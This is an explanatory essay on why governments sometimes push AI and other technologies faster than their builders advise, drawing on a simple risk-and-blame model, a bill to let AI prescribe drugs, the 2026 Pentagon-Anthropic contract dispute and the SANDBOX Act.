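# Why Lawmakers Sometimes Push AI and Other New Technology Faster Than Its Builders Advise

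## What it means for lawmakers to be ahead of builders

Governments help decide how fast a new technology enters public life, often while arguing with its builders, the companies or people who develop it. Builders usually want fewer restrictions and lawmakers want more, but occasionally the positions reverse. A parliament legalizes a machine that no company is ready to sell, or a health minister sets a date by which hospitals must use software that its developer still calls experimental. This is surprising because builders earn money when a product sells. They also know its faults better than legislators do, so a lawmaker who overrides their caution is acting on less information.

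American AI policy has many examples of the ordinary pattern, in which lawmakers propose rules and the industry resists them. In 2025 Republican senator Josh Hawley co-sponsored a Democrat's bill to make AI companies liable under product safety laws, and Democratic senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for displaced workers that leading AI companies would pay into. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* reported that one lobbyist called the tone of Kelly's plan "hostile" and that a director of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, said she preferred voluntary partnerships. The same pattern appears in the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto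 it. Lamont signed the bill. In California, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that legislators were determined to pass guardrails despite a "lobbying blitz" by companies.

A reversal requires a gap between what a government does and what the builders advised, so looser rules alone don't qualify. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has introduced a "sandbox" bill that would let companies seek decade-long waivers from federal regulations. Cruz is at odds with other lawmakers, some of them in his own party, but the technology industry supports his bill. Both the government's actions and the builders' advice need some clarifying before a case can be called a reversal.

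### Permitting, promoting and mandating

A government can permit a technology by removing a legal bar to it, promote it with subsidies, purchases, publicity or better infrastructure, or mandate it by requiring somebody to use it or an agency to allow it by a certain date. For example, a state permits sidewalk delivery robots by amending its pedestrian code, promotes them by paying shops to rent them, and mandates them by ordering every post office to run one by 2030. An adoption target states how widely, or by what date, a government wants a technology to be in use. It is a kind of promotion if nothing happens when officials miss it, and close to a mandate if their careers depend on meeting it.

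A permissive law allows a deployment without requiring anyone to carry it out, so a legislature needs little more than a vote to pass one. To deploy, the builder has to pay for engineers, staff and insurance, and it faces most of the damages if the robot knocks someone down. A legislature can therefore legalize sidewalk robots before any robot on the market can handle curbs. The law is then ahead of the technology, and pedestrians notice no difference. It may have an effect later, because once a company judges its robot good enough, it can deploy it without a further public decision, and officials have lost the occasion on which they would have asked to see the evidence.

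Whether a law is permissive depends on what was legal before it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *How Governments Can Clear the Road for Self-Driving Cars*, warned states that a special statute was a poor way to attract developers. Many forms of automated driving may already have been legal, so a new law could add conditions where none had existed. Nevada required companies testing there to register their vehicles in the state even if they were already registered elsewhere, which meant changing license plates at the border. Google had pushed for the Nevada and California laws, then resisted bills in other states as too restrictive. Smith preferred more routine measures, such as repainting faded lane markings so that lane-keeping systems work on more roads. His full-length article, *How Governments Can Promote Automated Driving* (2017), sets out nearly 50 such steps.

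Lawmakers get furthest ahead of builders when they require people to use a product, because it then goes into use whether or not its maker thinks it is ready. A deadline for an agency is weaker, because it requires officials to approve the technology by a set date but leaves builders free not to release it.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, Congress writes the statutes, and federal agencies turn them into detailed rules and decide on individual products. The Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration for medicines and medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors. States control much of the rest, including policing, education and most traffic law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) applied the same division to AI in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, arguing that states are well placed to govern particular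 uses, such as software that evaluates mortgage applications, and that the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of models, which is a national business.

Congress can also bar the states from making their own rules, which lawyers call preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has typically put a federal rule in place of the state rules it removed. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, however, blocked state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and also cut federal regulation of the same matters, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Preemption can therefore loosen the rules, but it can also tighten them if a single national regulator becomes a bottleneck. Critics say both the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have become bottlenecks.

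Congress has not yet settled whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Such an order does not repeal state laws, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) suggested that the administration's legal theories might face significant obstacles in court. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found no indication that the White House had sued a state or withheld money. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according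 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the developers of the largest models, proposed rewriting its preemption clause so that state laws with stronger protections would survive.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026) cites a New York University tally of around 109 AI laws and 28 data center laws in 2026, as of July. The two counts come from different organizations, so they do not show a trend.

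China divides the work differently, between central and local regulators. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, distinguishes restrictive regulation, which limits what firms can do, from facilitative regulation, which gives them more freedom. The main central AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is a Communist Party body that reports directly to Xi Jinping. It uses both kinds of regulation, but it puts security and one-party rule first and can accept less short-term growth to protect them. In the cities, local offices of the industry ministry and other economic agencies take the lead, and their job is to promote growth. Fiscal reforms in 1994 left local governments with a smaller share of the taxes they collect and more to pay for, and officials whose localities outperform others have a better chance of promotion. Cities therefore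 compete to loosen conditions for firms, and Beijing later adopts the successful experiments as national policy.

In Shenzhen, for example, the standing committee of the city's People's Congress passed the *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen*, which also contain ethical rules against discrimination and invasions of privacy. So a report that "China" is speeding up AI may describe the actions of a city bureau, while the Cyberspace Administration is tightening its rules for the same firms.

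### Three yardsticks for what builders advise

Builders give advice publicly in speeches, testimony and blog posts, and through lobbyists in meetings and draft amendments. Their conduct is also a kind of advice, including when and to whom they release a product, what limits they place on it, and what they warn users about.

Public statements are the easiest to find and to make. They also have several audiences, since a chief executive who addresses a legislature knows that customers, investors and employees are listening.

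Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies in the second quarter of 2026. Federal disclosures list the subjects companies lobbied on but not which side they took. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $2 million that quarter on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company would list "AI safety standards" whether it wanted strict standards or none. Letters and written comments are better evidence of what companies want. CCIA's veto request in Connecticut makes its position clear, although a trade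 group speaks for its members jointly and may hide differences among them.

Conduct is often the most telling evidence, because holding back a product means losing sales, but it also needs careful reading. In terms of use that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only" and told users not to rely on it for important advice. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted this with the company's marketing of Copilot as an AI co-worker. The headline overstates a real contrast, because $30 a month is the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, which the terms exclude unless it adopts them itself. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language"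 from Copilot's start as a search companion and promised to change it. The article also found milder warnings in the terms of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers write such clauses to limit liability, so they are better evidence of what a company refuses to be held responsible for than of what its engineers think.

So the three yardsticks can give different results for the same firm at the same time. For example, a robot maker's chief executive might tell a conference that the machine is ready for any street, while the company's lobbyists ask the state for a cap on damages and the company runs the robot only on a flat university campus.

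The political scientists Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, pointed out how hard it is to tell whether a firm's stated position is what it wants or what it has resigned itself to. Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, examined this problem in the creation of Medicare, the American public health insurance program for the elderly. In February 1965 a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support a Republican plan that later became part of the program. Broockman concluded from recorded telephone calls, minutes of closed committee sessions and the business groups' own papers that business did not want Medicare, although the letter read alone suggests that it did. The 1964 election had made some version of the program almost certain to pass, and its opponents were offering other plans in the hope of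 stopping the larger one. The committee chairman, Wilbur Mills, then unexpectedly combined three rival plans into a single bill.

Broockman gives four common reasons for misstating a preference, all of which apply to technology. A robot maker that expects a strict law may endorse a mild one. It may praise a governor's plan to get a seat on the task force. It may accept a costly pilot program because the towns that come to depend on the robots will defend them later. And it may seem unenthusiastic about a permissive bill it would gladly accept, hoping to get a cap on damages added. This last tactic can make the lawmaker look more eager than the builder when the builder is only bargaining.

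Broockman's remedy is to compare what the same actor said at different times and to different audiences. For technology laws, this means comparing testimony with investor calls, and statements made before an election with those made after it. The method is limited for recent cases because Broockman had archives that opened decades after the event, and nobody yet has the equivalent for AI.

### Four classes of case

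Comparing what a government did with what the builders advised gives four classes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | Where the builders stand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of every builder | No builder with a known position wants the step yet | A state orders hospitals to use surgical robots while all the makers ask for two more years of trials |
| Ahead of some builders, allied with others | Some builders advise waiting and others asked for the step | A city opens its sidewalks to robots at one maker's urging, while two rivals want a speed limit first |
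| Ahead of the regulator, not the builders | The builders want the step and the responsible agency resists | A legislature orders an agency to license a vending kiosk whose maker has sought approval for years |
| Only apparently ahead | The builders urge caution in public and lobby for the step | A company's founder calls for a slow rollout of tutoring software while its lobbyists draft the bill to put it in every school |

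The first class is the hardest to prove, because a single enthusiastic start-up moves a case into the second. Investors complicate the classification further because they fund the technology without building it, and they often lobby alongside the builders. For example, the members of the trade group Chamber of Progress include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as well as Google, Apple and Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). A lawmaker who follows investors while developers hesitate is ahead of the builders but still has support from part of the industry.

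AI builders often disagree with each other. TechCentral.ie describes Anthropic as focusing its message on safety and tighter regulation, while OpenAI was pushing to stop states from passing their own AI laws. On that description, a Congress that overrode state AI laws without replacing them would be ahead of Anthropic's stated position while giving OpenAI much of what it had asked for.

Resistance from an agency can also make lawmakers seem ahead of builders when they are only ahead of the agency. News coverage of a legislature overruling cautious officials shows one part of government hurrying another, and readers may assume that the companies are being hurried too. If a builder already had an application waiting, lawmakers were not ahead of that builder.

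Builders also change their positions, so each case has to be classified by what they advised when the government acted. A law that every builder thought premature may match their wishes two years later, once the product works. Some cases will stay undecided between "ahead of every builder" and "only apparently ahead", because deciding requires draft bills and letters to committee staff that companies seldom publish.

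## Who pays when deployment goes wrong

Builders and lawmakers lose different things when a new product hurts someone. The company pays damages, loses customers, and may have to withdraw the product, as Uber did with its test cars in Arizona after one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018. A legislator who voted to allow the product loses something only if voters connect the injury with the vote and still remember it at the next election. So they can disagree about going ahead even when they expect the same risk of an accident.

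### Credit and blame

In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew attributed much of what members of Congress do to their need to win re-election. They advertise their names, take public positions, and claim credit by persuading voters that they personally got the government to do something those voters like. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that survey respondents believe such claims and respond well to them, and that legislators who make more of them are more effective. But few people notice the claims, so a technology bill usually earns a legislator little credit. Legislators who want credit do better with a subject that newspapers will cover.

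Position taking carries even less political risk because it needs no result. A sponsor can please people who like self-driving cars by introducing a bill about them, and keep their approval even if the bill dies in committee.

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains, so politicians often work harder to avoid blame than to claim credit. They keep a subject off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to somebody else, or join whichever side is winning. Sometimes they even give up a power that would have won them credit, because using it would also expose them to blame.

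The wish to avoid blame doesn't always lead lawmakers to restrict what builders want to sell. A politician can avoid blame for an accident either by preventing it or by keeping some distance from it, and distance is often easier to arrange. Time provides some of that distance. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, joins credit claiming and blame avoidance in one theory and uses it to examine American asbestos policy from the 1920s through the 1980s. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, when most of the legislators who could have restricted the mineral have left office.

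### A small model

Let q be the probability that deploying a product leads to a serious accident. The table lists the other quantities, with invented values for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| b | The builder's profit from deploying | 20 |
| L | The builder's loss if an accident happens | 600 |
| c | The credit a lawmaker gets for backing deployment | 3 |
| P | The political cost to a lawmaker who takes all the blame | 50 |
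| a | The share of the blame that reaches the lawmaker before the next election | 0.2 |
| v | Benefit to other people that the builder cannot charge for | 40 |
| H | Total harm from an accident, whoever bears it | 800 |

With these numbers, the builder deploys if b > q·L, or q is below 20/600 (3.3%). The lawmaker backs deployment if c > q·a·P, or q is below 3/(0.2 × 50) (30%). The public as a whole gains if b + v > q·H, or q is below 60/800 (7.5%). The lawmaker's quantities can be in votes while the others are in money, because each party compares only its own gains with its own losses.

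Subtracting expected losses from gains gives each party's net position at different levels of risk.

| Accident probability | Builder | Lawmaker | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +8 | +2.8 | +44 |
| 5% | −10 | +2.5 | +20 |
| 10% | −40 | +2.0 | −20 |
| 35% | −190 | −0.5 | −220 |

When the chance of an accident is 5%, the builder waits, although the public would gain 20 from deployment. The builder is more cautious than the public interest requires because it would bear most of the harm from an accident but collects only a third of the benefit. A lawmaker who gets the product into use therefore helps the public. When the chance is 10%, the same push leaves the public 20 worse off. The lawmaker gains about the same in both cases, and so has little reason to find out which one applies.

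Most of this depends on a, the share of the blame that reaches the lawmaker. If all of it did (a = 1), the lawmaker's threshold would fall from 30% to 6%, which is stricter than the public's. At a = 0.8 the two thresholds would match. The same legislator can therefore be reckless about one technology and overcautious about another, depending on how easily voters can trace an accident back to a vote. Accidents are easy to trace to an agency official who signs an approval, and that official gets little credit, which may be why legislatures so often find agencies slow.

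A permissive law doesn't change what the builder stands to gain or lose. At q = 5% the builder still expects to lose 10, so it waits, and the lawmaker gets credit for the law without risking an accident. To get the product into use without a mandate, the government has to change those gains or losses. A subsidy would have to exceed 10 at q = 5% and 40 at q = 10%. A cap on damages also works if it brings the builder's total loss from an accident below 400 in the first case or 200 in the second. In this model, a total loss of about 267 would give the builder the same threshold as the public, 7.5%. In reality q isn't fixed, because a builder with less to lose may spend less on testing, making the product more dangerous than it was when legislators chose the cap.

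Competition also changes the builder's decision. Suppose a rival is about to launch and waiting would cost the builder 15 in lost market. At q = 5%, the builder expects to lose only 10 by deploying, so it deploys a product it would rather hold back. If a rule held back every company, the builder would lose nothing by waiting. It can therefore sell the product and ask for the rule without contradicting itself, which is roughly the position of the AI companies that have asked for a common slowdown. The public may still be worse off with such a rule, because at 5% it gains 20 from deployment. With these numbers, competition leads the builder to deploy at a risk above the public's threshold only when waiting would cost the builder more than 25.

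The model assumes that everybody agrees on q. But a lawmaker may believe the product is safer than the builder thinks it is, in which case unequal losses aren't needed to explain the disagreement. New safety evidence should change that lawmaker's mind, but it should have much less effect on one who expects to escape the blame.

### AI as a prescriber of drugs

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) is a bill that would do little more than grant permission. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug" before a pharmacist can dispense certain medicines. According to AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an online copy of the bill, that phrase would include AI and machine learning technology on two conditions. A state statute must authorize the technology to prescribe the drug in question, and the Food and Drug Administration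 (FDA) must have approved, cleared or authorized the technology under one of four listed sections of the law. One of these, section 510(k), is for devices that work similarly to earlier ones, and another covers emergency use. According to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from Rep. David Schweikert's office, the bill does not specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescription.

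Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, after similar bills in 2021 and 2023 never left committee. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and was still there in late February 2025. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it.

In 2024, Schweikert said of the technology, "It's here," and that Congress now had to build the infrastructure around it. Stewart (2025) interviewed physicians for the Medscape article *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine*, and they disagreed. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, said the bill referred to technology that "doesn't exist yet". He knew of no evidence that any AI in ordinary use prescribed as well as a physician, and he first wanted a randomized trial in which some patients got drugs on the AI's advice and others did not. Parikh is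 a builder of sorts himself, because he develops AI tools that might one day help doctors choose drugs, although he works at a university and has no product to defend.

In early 2025 OpenAI's terms of use also barred people from using its output to make medical decisions about a person, and Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review healthcare advice before it reached a patient. Like Microsoft's "entertainment purposes" clause, these terms partly serve to limit liability. But liability is one of the losses in the model, so refusing it is good evidence that a company didn't think the profit was worth the risk.

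The bill's two conditions protect patients. They also put a state legislature and a federal agency between the sponsor and anyone harmed by an AI prescription, which lowers a in the model. If a patient died, the sponsor could point out that the state had authorized the software and the FDA had cleared it. The text doesn't show that Schweikert intended this, since a careful drafter who wasn't thinking about blame would probably include the same conditions.

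The FDA condition may also be weaker than it looks. Parikh called it "a little bit of a red herring," because the FDA tends to approve AI devices on past data from one or a few institutions, with fewer patients than a drug trial would need. He also pointed out that a hospital might use a traditional device on one or two patients a day but apply an algorithm to every patient. A fault in the algorithm would reach far more people before anyone noticed, which means a larger H for the same probability of a fault.

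The case for the bill rests on v, the benefit to people who can't easily see a doctor. Only 55% of Americans say they can get and afford good healthcare, and Parikh thought it reasonable that the shortage had prompted this discussion. Matthew DeCamp, a physician and ethicist at the University of Colorado, could imagine software prescribing from a checklist for simple, low-risk conditions if a human, perhaps by the end of the day, reviewed and signed its decisions.

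Samuel Cho, a spine surgeon at Mount Sinai in New York, warned that if companies released such models to see what would happen and patients were harmed, the whole field could be set back several years. In the model's terms, a careful builder can suffer part of L because of a careless rival's accident. Careful builders therefore have a reason to want strict rules even when they don't plan to launch anything themselves.

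By 2026 at least one company wanted to go ahead. Utah's Department of Commerce announced in January that software from a start-up, Doctronic, would renew existing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, under a state program that relaxes rules for AI trials. Renewals are much narrower than the prescribing that H.R. 238 would allow. The pilot also differs from the bill because the state was acting together with a builder. When Schweikert introduced his bill, he was ahead of the builders whose own rules forbade this use, but the bill would not have required any of them to change those rules.

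He may have gained something anyway. His office posted Stewart's article, including the physicians' objections, on his official website. This fits Mayhew's view, quoted in Algara's lecture slides *Introduction to American Politics*, that for a congressman "to be perceived at all is to be perceived favorably."

### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the United States executive branch tried to make an AI company lift limits that the company considered necessary. Congress held no vote on it. The Department of Defense was buying AI for its own use, so it had a purchaser's power over the company, which a legislature passing a permissive law lacks.

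The department had accepted the limits before. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout that time, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

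Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits, and only one was entirely about accidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This is a claim about q and H. On surveillance, the company argued partly that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is again a claim about reliability. But it also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of rights, an objection that better engineering would not resolve.

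In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) began from the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. He made the same reliability argument in his private emails, which the lawsuit made public, as in his public statement. So the company passes Broockman's test of comparing what it told different audiences.

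The department also based its case on risk but weighed the risks differently. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* quotes the department's January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy gave the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into its contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also objected on principle to a vendor having a say in operations. On February 24 he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The worry had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic had no technical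 way to enforce the limits, which existed only in the contract.

Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Rosen says had applied to vendors linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

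In the model, the ultimatum had the same effect as a rival's launch, because it made waiting more costly. At q = 10%, the illustrative builder gives in once refusal costs more than 40. Anthropic told the court that with the penalties in force, its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it still refused. Either it expected an accident to cost it even more, or it was protecting something the model leaves out. Anthropic's own explanation at least partly supports the second reading, since it said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company.

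It is less clear how much blame would reach the officials. Foreign civilians killed by a faulty autonomous weapon don't vote in American elections, and secrecy can hide the cause of a failure for years. But if a weapon killed American soldiers, voters would probably hear about it quickly. The department's own Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, but, as Rosen notes, it is internal policy, so the department can revise it without Congress.

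OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" language as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head. It reportedly also negotiated safeguards, including restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on directing fully autonomous weapons, and kept its models in the cloud with its own cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how far these safeguards bind the department. Amodei called them "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. If the reports are right, OpenAI wanted limits on the same two uses as Anthropic, and the companies disagreed about whether the department's terms were good enough. In that case, the department was pushing deployment further than Anthropic advised, but it is much less clear that it was pushing further than OpenAI advised.

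Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists briefs supporting Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, and from four technology trade groups, including CCIA. These briefs are weak evidence of what other builders thought of Claude's reliability, because a trade group can object to how the government punished a supplier without having any view on autonomous weapons.

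Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the lawsuit went on. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the parallel designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts that court's four-page decision with Lin's 43-page ruling. The appeals judges weighed possible financial harm to one company against having courts manage military AI during a war. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the administration had appealed Lin's order.

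Lin's final ruling on August 27 mostly favored Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand, and misused the supply chain law. She gave weight to the government's contradictory conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. According to Outlook Business, it already planned to finish phasing out Claude by September 30. After the ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

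On September 25 the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. In Lin's court, neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot shut down a model once the department has it. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

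Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. The Washington majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. If that view stands, a builder can lose the government's business for warning about its own product, and the official who overrides the warning needs only to have acted reasonably. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

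## The argument from competition with other countries

The Pentagon's AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". That ranking makes sense only if a rival is moving quickly, and American officials usually have China in mind. Legislators use this race framing well beyond military matters, presenting a policy choice as a contest with another country that looser rules help to win.

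An official who wants to show that a safety rule weakens the country needs four premises: a contest exists, rules slow the country that adopts them, being first brings a lasting advantage, and looser rules lead to more deployment. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He leaves aside whether "arms race" is a good metaphor and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise.

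### Testing the premises

There is good evidence of a contest between China and the United States, because both governments say they are in one. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that China should hold the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. In the United States, members of both parties talk about beating China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to do so, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China."

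The argument is weaker for everyday uses of AI than for the most capable models. Two countries can plausibly compete to build those models, which have military uses, but it is much harder to see what Americans would lose if software started renewing prescriptions in Chinese hospitals first. China's own adoption targets concern how widely people use AI, which is a different contest from building the best model. A bill that relaxes the rules for every use of AI extends an argument about military competition to products such as loan software.

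Abiri himself concedes one example in the best argument that rules slow a country down. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages.

Abiri nevertheless rejects what he calls the "low drag" assumption, the belief that removing rules would speed a country up enough to matter in a race. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms test new financial products under supervision. It cut the average wait for authorization by 40 percent, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced user fees and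 later reforms.

These examples support less than Abiri claims. The drug figures compare slow regulation with fast regulation, so they don't show how either compares with no regulation. Firms that finish a sandbox may have been stronger to begin with, and another study he cites put the gain in funding at 15 percent. He also offers an investor survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets. The evidence better supports his milder conclusion that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate."

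Abiri's evidence from China partly supports the race argument and partly undercuts it. He argues that China is no "wild west", citing Baidu, which held back its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. He also argues that oversight need not halt deployment, since most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. Filings went faster once the paperwork had a standard form, so the two findings are consistent. A six-month wait is the kind of delay that the race argument warns about, but it also shows that the supposedly unrestrained rival accepted one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped an earlier draft's blanket licensing but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

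Supporters argue that a lead in AI can last because few can afford the data centers, the United States restricts chip exports, and customers rarely switch once a model is built into their software. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security have argued that an early lead compounds. Abiri responds that the gap has narrowed. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

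Some of the convergence between American and Chinese models may come from the tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but two models that score near the top of an exam will look alike even if one is better at harder work. In late 2026 the best openly released models, which are Chinese, still trailed the strongest American ones by some months. That American lead hasn't become the unassailable one that would justify postponing safety rules until after the race.

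Abiri adds that a lead gained without safeguards may not make the leader safer, because rivals soon get the same capabilities and each country is then exposed to misuse and accidents that began in the other. He expects machine-made disinformation and cyberattacks first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody controls. But if capabilities spread within months, strict rules in one country can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long. Amodei made a related point to the Senate in 2023, saying that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. The fast spread of capabilities therefore weakens the case for racing and for restraint by one country alone. The case for rules that bind both countries still stands, but governments have made little progress on those. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which the United States and China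 joined, committed its signatories only to meet again.

The last premise, that looser rules produce more deployment, is most plausible where a rule predates the technology and nobody has revised it. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* calls such rules "set-it-and-forget-it" regulation. The premise is least plausible where something other than the rule holds the builder back, as in the earlier model of unequal losses.

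### The SANDBOX Act

On September 10, 2025, Cruz released a framework for AI law and the first bill under it. He told a hearing that day that the race with China was "existential to the future of the American economy" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*). The framework aims to promote economic growth, protect free speech, end conflicting state AI rules, combat AI-enabled fraud, and defend human dignity.

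The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run a program of temporary waivers from federal agency rules. A waiver could cover regulations, guidance documents and an agency's published answers to common questions. It could not suspend a statute, but it could suspend a rule that a statute had ordered an agency to write, so some statutes might lose much of their effect for the company holding the waiver.

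Applicants need a business based in the United States, or a plan to set one up, but they don't have to develop AI. The bill covers any product that contains AI "in whole or in part" and any business model or production method that uses it, so a meatpacker with AI scheduling software could apply.

OSTP would send each application to the responsible agency, which would have 90 days to answer and could ask for 30 more. If the agency did not answer, OSTP would presume it had no objection. An agency that refused would have to describe the risks in writing, estimate their likelihood, and explain why it could not approve part of the request. The applicant could then appeal to the director of OSTP, who could grant the waiver anyway.

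The agency would weigh the risks of harm to health and safety, of unfair or deceptive practices, and of "economic damage", which the bill limits to physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Savings lost to bad AI advice would therefore count only if the practice was unfair or deceptive.

A waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times, so a company could operate under one for up to ten years. OSTP would have to renew it unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement. Each year OSTP's director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and the bill would speed those proposals to a vote.

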